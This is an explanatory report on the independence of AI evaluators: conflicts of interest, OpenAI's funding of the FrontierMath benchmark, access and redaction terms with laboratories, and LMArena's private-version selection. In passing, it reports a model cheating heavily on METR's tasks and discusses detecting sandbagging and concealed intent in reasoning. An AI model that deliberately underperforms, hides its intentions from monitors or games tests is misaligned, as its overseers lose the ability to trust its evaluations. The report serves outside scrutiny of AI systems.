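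METR's documented links to laboratories are through individuals. An older page on its website disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser, was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He was also Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy at the time. The link to Anthropic is relevant to METR's work because METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The disclosure establishes a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Karnofsky influenced an evaluation.

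METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She also disclosed that she signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left, though she has since received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. If it had been enforceable, the clause could have been more awkward than the shares, because her job might involve criticising OpenAI in public.

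METR and Epoch AI publish their donors' names, but the lists do not show which donors own shares in Anthropic or any other laboratory. Anyone who thinks these holdings matter would need to investigate each donor.

METR refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Under an earlier policy, it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. Many of those employees own shares in their companies, so the earlier policy could have made METR depend indirectly on the companies' success. The current policy removes most of that risk, although its wording seems to allow gifts from former employees who kept their shares.

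### Rules on conflicts of interest

METR refuses to take laboratories' money, but an evaluator can also defend charging them for its work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It will not accept payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, or other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation cannot take part in evaluating it.

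Both policies leave the evaluators partly dependent on the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no fees, but it uses free tokens from the companies for general research, so it benefits from their goodwill beyond any single evaluation. Apollo Research charges for its work, so it needs repeat clients. Its ban on payment by results would stop a client from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the client could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

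Epoch AI's policy lies somewhere in between. Before agreeing to work with a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and it has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Editorial independence protects what Epoch AI writes about its results, but it helps less if a client has already influenced the choice of questions or if the work stays private.

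| Evaluator | Money from laboratories | Main stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free tokens | Refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies; discloses conflicts it cannot remove |
| Epoch AI | Contract fees | Seeks full editorial independence; discloses industry sponsorship |
| LMArena | Fees for evaluations | Open-source method |
| Artificial Analysis | Fees for private benchmarking | No payment for public results, method changes or listing; anonymous retests |
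| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No payment by results; staff with a financial interest stay out |

The Gujarat reform went further than any of these policies, because plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Artificial Analysis already retests models anonymously, which is similar to the reform's repeat measurements. But an evaluator cannot arrange independent assignment or pooled payment alone, because someone else has to collect the money and decide who tests whom.

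## What happened between OpenAI and Epoch AI over FrontierMath?

Epoch AI's promise to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements grew out of a dispute over FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, which it launched in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist mathematician several hours and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number. The model can reason at length and run code, and then submits a short program that returns its answer for automatic grading. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the scores were reliable only if the problems stayed secret.

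### The missing funder

OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI did not mention this in its paper when the benchmark appeared. No leading model could then solve more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled a new model, o3, which scored 25.2%. The same day Epoch AI issued a fifth version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

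That line omitted that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen most of the answers, which mattered most to anyone reading the o3 score. This came out only in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken part had they known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

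Tamay Besiroglu apologised on behalf of Epoch AI, which he left a few months later to found Mechanize. He wrote that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start, above all with the mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the contract required OpenAI's permission before any public disclosure. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract only partly explains why contributors were uninformed. It never prevented Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many did not know even that.

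Epoch AI admitted these failures, which also affected the o3 score's value as evidence. A reader who trusted Epoch AI but not OpenAI could have taken the 25.2% score as close to an outside check, but OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it owned. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claim that AGI is near, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). Marcus wanted to know how far OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

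### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. An outsider would have trouble proving that a company had broken such an agreement, even a written one. The agreement, as he described it, also did not rule out testing successive versions of a model on the benchmark and keeping whatever changes raised the score.

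Besiroglu had initially written as though the held-out set already protected the benchmark. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, corrected him, saying that Epoch AI was still developing the set. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

An OpenAI employee responded to the suspicion in statements collected by bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all". According to the employee, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after freezing its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If true, this rules out both training on the answers and tuning the model to improve its score. The claim carries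 some weight because it is specific and a former employee could contradict it, but outsiders cannot check it.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It seems to have kept these promises when xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a score of 2% on its hardest problems, noting that errors connecting to the model had affected 8 of the 48 attempts.

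### From 25% to 10%

On 18 April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI published its own test of the model, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) described this as worse than OpenAI had originally stated, and anyone who already suspected the company could easily have read the result as proof.

But the two scores came from different test conditions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive" settings, which used a great deal of computing power on each problem. When the lower figure came out, OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, also said that the public version was a different model from the one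 it had tested, and that all its compute settings were smaller. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Epoch AI suggested that the gap might also arise because OpenAI used a more powerful harness or tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, rather than the later set of 290 that Epoch AI used. The change of problems is unlikely to account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and the model had failed the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%.

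Computing power is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, and the fair complaint against OpenAI is that it promoted a figure its customers could not reproduce. No one has shown that OpenAI invented the figure. It also did not hide the settings, although only listeners who noticed Chen's remark would have known that they mattered.

Epoch AI's test could not confirm the 25.2%, because OpenAI had not released the version of o3 that achieved it. If anything, the low score counts slightly against the theory that o3 had memorised the answers. Recalling an answer takes little computing power, so a model that had memorised most of the solutions should have scored above 10% even with limited computing power. This assumes that the released model was trained on much the same data as the December version, which outsiders cannot confirm.

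A forecaster who took the December figure as a measure of what people could soon use would have been too optimistic, but only for a short time. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% on the 290 problems, which Google had no access to.

### Shared and held-out problems

Epoch AI eventually had enough held-out problems to test the suspicion that OpenAI's models had learned the answers OpenAI could see. If they had, the models should have scored higher on the shared problems than on the held-out ones.

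The original problems form Tiers 1 to 3 and range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237, which left 53 solutions held out. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. The Tier 4 arrangement is safer because a laboratory that has a problem's statement can pay a mathematician to solve it.

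Epoch AI reported the split for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures, published in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved, of those shared with OpenAI | Solved, of those held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
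| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI reasonably concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the shared problems. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but the Tiers 1 to 3 comparison is weak because it has only 53 held-out problems. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point disadvantage on the shared problems to a 25-point advantage, so a moderate leak could easily go undetected.

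The three Tier 4 results are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same 48 problems. Perhaps the held-out problems were simply easier, and a leak raised scores on the shared problems without closing the gap. Models from companies that never had access, such as Gemini or Claude, would make a good control. If they also scored higher on the held-out problems, by a similar margin, then difficulty would explain the pattern. If OpenAI's models did unusually well on the shared problems by comparison, there would again be reason to suspect a leak.

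Comparing scores on the two sets can reveal memorised answers but not every advantage of access. OpenAI could have used the shared problems to learn what Epoch AI's mathematicians like to ask, and then improved its models at that kind of mathematics. Scores would have risen on both sets, so the comparison would not have revealed the advantage. This would be less serious than memorising the answers, but OpenAI's competitors did not have the shared problems. Only the employee's denial addresses this possibility, and it covers o1 and o3, not the later models in the table.

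Some honest solutions also required less mathematics than the problem writers had intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's writer, that let it skip much of the work. OpenAI's models solved two problems written by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone using numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI allows models to search the web and accepted both solutions to Pantone's problems as valid. A forecaster who reads the score as a measure of original reasoning would still have to discount it a little.

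### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2026 Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath that were unrelated to OpenAI's access. On 11 May it announced, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4.

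Errors like these can cause the grader to reject a correct answer. In January, Epoch AI had already found that several OpenAI models had lost credit because one Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader and another was stated incorrectly. The June correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore roughly right for comparing companies but too low as a measure of how good AI was at mathematics, which matters more for timelines.

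The errors may already have misled Epoch AI's own analysts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, written before anyone knew how many problems were faulty, counted every Tier 1 to 3 problem that any model had solved in any run Epoch AI had collected. The total was 165 of 290, or 57%, and the article estimated that this share would level off below 70%. The later review found no error in 57% of Tier 1 to 3 problems, the same share. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because models could still get credit on some of the faulty problems, but it suggests that errors in the test caused some of the models' apparent limit.

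The errors also make the comparison of shared and held-out problems less certain. If more of Tier 4's 19 faulty problems were in the shared set, that alone could explain why OpenAI's models scored lower there. Repeating the comparison on the corrected problems would show whether it did.

Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. If the 2026 data audit for OpenAI was part of the review that led to the second version, OpenAI helped pay for a correction that raised its own scores. The correction also raised its competitors' scores, and leaving known errors in place would hardly have been more neutral. Still, Epoch AI has made only 12 problems public, so outsiders have to trust that it corrected the rest properly.

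Other changes make FrontierMath scores harder to compare over time. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold because more and more models were reaching the old one. It retested only some recent, high-performing models under the new limit, so part of the rise in scores between early 2025 and 2026 may come from the higher limit.

### Tier 4 after GPT-6 Astra

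In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. That corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, because Epoch AI's standard scores exclude the two public problems among the tier's 43. Soon afterwards Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

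Astra's score is high enough to indicate how it did on the held-out problems, even without a published split. Epoch AI had removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remained, and Astra missed at most one problem in the whole tier. If Epoch AI had not shared the held-out problems in the meantime, Astra solved at least 12 of 13 problems whose answers OpenAI had never been given, which memorised answers cannot explain.

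Competitors' scores support the same conclusion. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the problems, so that access was evidently not needed for a high score by 2026. This is little evidence of whether it helped o3 in 2024.

OpenAI published Astra's score itself, in a product announcement that also quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The quotation does not affect the score, but readers who had stopped trusting Epoch AI in January 2025 would not be reassured to see one of its staff quoted in its sponsor's publicity.

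Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer for a laboratory to obtain in advance. One collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses programs called verifiers to check proposed solutions. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is among those that have paid for work on them. This time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organization will grant access on the same terms to everyone and "not exclusively to any entity".

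For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 conjectures still open on a website devoted to the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a wrong answer key can no longer affect the result. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

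## What do evaluators accept in return for access to models?

Epoch AI could not name OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor without OpenAI's permission. Evaluators agree to similar restrictions with laboratories in return for pre-deployment access, meaning use of a model before its public release. METR made such an agreement in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and described the arrangement in some detail.

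METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

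OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators need written approval before they publish. The terms of the agreement and anything evaluators produce with an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. METR says it can publish results from publicly available models as it likes. OpenAI also says it checks drafts for factual accuracy, which goes further than the understanding METR describes. This check can catch mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say when the facts are in dispute.

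The cuts seem to have been modest so far. After OpenAI reviewed METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts covered details of the questions METR had asked OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. Still, if OpenAI had ever blocked a whole report, outsiders would probably not know.

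### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on 4 November. The next day it added access to the model's written reasoning, and METR sent questions about how OpenAI had trained and used the model. OpenAI provided a newer version on 7 November and answered the most important questions on 10 November. It confirmed on 11 November that the newer version was final, but warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

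This is a tight schedule for a process that usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR also learned of the bug from OpenAI. An evaluator testing an unreleased model has few ways to check independently that the laboratory has supplied the right version and that it works properly.

METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. This score does not depend on OpenAI's answers to METR's questions, because METR chose the tasks, ran them and reviewed the scoring. Since the model's release, other evaluators have been able to test it without asking OpenAI for early access.

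METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely, over the next six months, to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control. It relied on assurances from OpenAI that it assumed were true but had not verified.

| What OpenAI told METR | What METR needed it for | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It had not suppressed the model's relevant abilities or directly trained it to hide bad intentions in its reasoning | To rule out a misleadingly low score | Reasoning from 81 runs |
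| The model's abilities matched what its training computation would predict, and there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | To rule out a leap in the ability to deceive testers | A score in line with the trend |
| It knew of nothing that contradicted METR's main results and had shared any technique that would drastically improve them | To rule out poor elicitation | Trials with other harnesses |
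| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | To rule out easy chances for sabotage | None given |
| Confidential information about METR's forecasting assumptions | To put an upper limit on progress over six months | The past trend in time horizons |

METR could partly check the assurance about elicitation. It tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to perform considerably worse than METR's own, though METR did not run the two on exactly the same tasks. It had much weaker evidence about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Its detection software had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier work, and human reviewers dismissed the few runs it flagged this time. But that result would be weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep signs of sandbagging out of its written reasoning,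 and METR could rely only on OpenAI's statement that it had not done so.

The six-month forecast also depended on how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. METR first assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models 60 days before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in its upper limit, a horizon of 20 hours. Readers can check METR's extrapolation but not the confidential information.

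METR wanted an upper limit on the danger, so it concentrated on ways it might have underestimated the model. None of the assurances covers the opposite error, a score inflated by training on similar tasks, so the table is of little use to a reader who suspects laboratories of exaggerating. That reader can reject the whole table and still use the measured time horizon, which matters most for timelines.

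### How the terms have changed

METR accepted weaker terms for its earliest tests. In 2024 it said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, which it had examined before their release in 2023. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI had not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) or test the final version, which was better at solving problems.

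METR now labels its evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the fifteen reports it lists on particular models, twelve are partnerships, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. Partnership terms differ considerably, and the label does not show how.

OpenAI's formal terms had barely changed by June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same kind of non-disclosure agreement and approval. METR got more access, including to the model's raw reasoning and to a version it calls "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards. But the model cheated so often that METR did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion depended more on OpenAI's figures than it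 would have if METR's own test had worked.

Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 gave it more say over the evaluator's wording. METR (2026) had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR wrote that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless cited external testing as consistent with its own finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development. Laboratories can therefore cite outside evaluators in support of their own conclusions even when they pay nothing for the evaluations.

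For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to agree terms with four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their internal models and non-public information about how they used those models. According to METR's legal adviser, Neal & Leroy, METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four. METR explained when it announced the project that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used. The private reports let METR discuss each company's secrets with that company, but the public sees only the evidence that the companies are willing to release.

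These terms have not stopped METR from criticising a laboratory. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) found that a report by Anthropic did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This counts against the theory that METR trades favourable verdicts for access, especially since Anthropic gave it much deeper access later that year.

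### Redactions with a label

That deeper access led to the November 2026 report on the pace of research at Anthropic, which Anthropic heavily redacted. In exchange, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

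This is better than cutting material without saying so, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. But METR says much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that the material was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence forecasters most want, because anything that explains why research is getting faster also helps competitors speed up. A second team could check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets if Anthropic gave it access.

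### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies without common rules in place.

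In 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public.

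Those terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access than METR and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review. This is reasonable while the two sides build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company.

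Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition that METR would meet but Accenture would not.

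OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's terms, which are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

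METR's agreement covers misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader scope. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks more like consultancy than outside scrutiny.

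thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says that norms for this kind of work have yet to settle.

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the firings could make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

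OpenAI's agreements focus on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, so they may provide more evidence about safety than about how fast the models are improving. METR's estimate of the pace of improvement at Anthropic came from a separate project, which began before the September pledges.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

An evaluator can avoid most of these conditions by waiting until a model is on sale. Artificial Analysis does this when it retests models from anonymous accounts, checking both speed and quality. Its founders called this a "mystery shopper policy" in their Latent Space interview and said they are open with the laboratories about it.

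Evaluators can easily check for special treatment by testing the public model through anonymous accounts. If the private and public versions score about the same, the laboratory probably has not supplied a stronger model for the test. A difference is harder to interpret, because scores vary from run to run and the laboratory may have changed the model for ordinary commercial reasons. Evaluators also have to wait until the model is released, when the press may already have reported the first score.

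Open-weight models give evaluators even more freedom. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run an identical copy. METR tested DeepSeek's and Qwen's models this way, without the companies' involvement. METR still needs a suitable hosting service, but the developer cannot swap the model, withdraw it or approve the report. Evaluators don't have this freedom with the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights private.

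Ordinary customers also see less than evaluators with special access. OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for signs of cheating. It has given some evaluators versions of its models with fewer safeguards, since a public model may refuse a hacking task that it could complete. An evaluator limited to the public version might mistake that refusal for a lack of ability.

### Which models get tested

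METR says its policy is always to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. A laboratory should therefore not be able to suppress an unwelcome figure for a public model. However, METR decides which estimates are good enough, and the policy does not cover models that are never made public.

Working with a company does not oblige METR to test that company's models. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a time horizon in spring 2026, even though METR regularly works with the companies that made them.

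Outsiders can infer little from these gaps. METR staff discuss unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and METR warns them that even confirming a lack of access can reveal something. It also tells them to avoid commenting on laboratories using non-public information, and to be wary of forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. As a result, some of the people best placed to improve public forecasts cannot share what they know.

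A missing model affects the trend only if it would have set a record or changed the slope. If GPT-5.5 would have had the longest time horizon of any model so far, METR's chart shows that progress later than it happened. Its absence matters very little to a forecaster who follows the leading models if it would have fallen below an existing record.

Evaluators who wait for public release also get their data later. Suppose laboratories have models 60 days before the public does, as METR first assumed for OpenAI. The best internal model would then have a horizon about 40% longer than the best public one if horizons double every four months, or about 20% longer if they double every seven. A constant two-month delay would shift every point on the chart equally without changing the growth rate. But if laboratories started holding models back for six months, evaluators who test only public models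 would see a slowdown even if internal progress had not slowed.

Early access can in principle correct for this. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR's calculation with Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave 1.9. METR attributed the difference to its use of data from unreleased models, according to Infobae. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The public cannot repeat the calculation without the unreleased scores.

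Two weeks after that report, METR published its tests of public models, in which Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. Other evaluators can test the same models, though not on METR's private tasks. But the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts most in response to the redacted Anthropic report, which its forecasters could not fully check.

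## How far can a company shape its place on LMArena?

Unlike METR's pre-release testing, LMArena's lets a laboratory enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see which one voters like best and release that one. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models. How much a laboratory gains from choosing a version this way depends on how LMArena turns votes into ratings.

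### From votes to ratings

Visitors to LMArena compare two anonymous answers and can vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. They learn the models' names only after voting.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports and gaming. It gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two ratings. On LMArena's scale, a model that leads its opponent by *D* points should win this share of the votes:

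*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. A computer calculates the ratings by finding the ones that make the actual votes most probable. If two models met only each other and one won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting lead would be 100 points. The method can also compare models that never meet. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C.

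Any rating based on a limited number of votes partly reflects luck. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes. A 20-point lead between two models with 1,200 votes each is therefore weak evidence that voters really prefer the leader.

### Private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how companies use LMArena. It draws on records of about 2 million votes, data on 243 public models from 42 providers, simulations, and some models that the researchers entered themselves.

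LMArena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them on the site itself. From January to March 2025, their software visited about 150 times a day and asked each pair of models who they were. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings. The researchers found 27 private models that appeared to be Meta's, all shortly before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic groups.

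Models can be wrong about who made them, as when several of LMArena's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT. But LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply to the study, and *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* quotes LMArena confirming that it helped Meta test Llama 4 before release.

LMArena published scores only for versions that companies released, so a company could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and never reveal the others.

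### The best of many

Choosing the highest-scoring version would raise a company's score even if all the versions were identical. If LMArena measures each copy with a standard error of 10 points, any one copy is as likely to score too low as too high, but the highest of ten will score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points. The table shows how much too high the top score is on average for two amounts of voting.

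| Identical copies tested | Excess of the best, with 1,200 votes each | Excess of the best, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point difference is unsurprising with so few votes. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this kind of chance difference.

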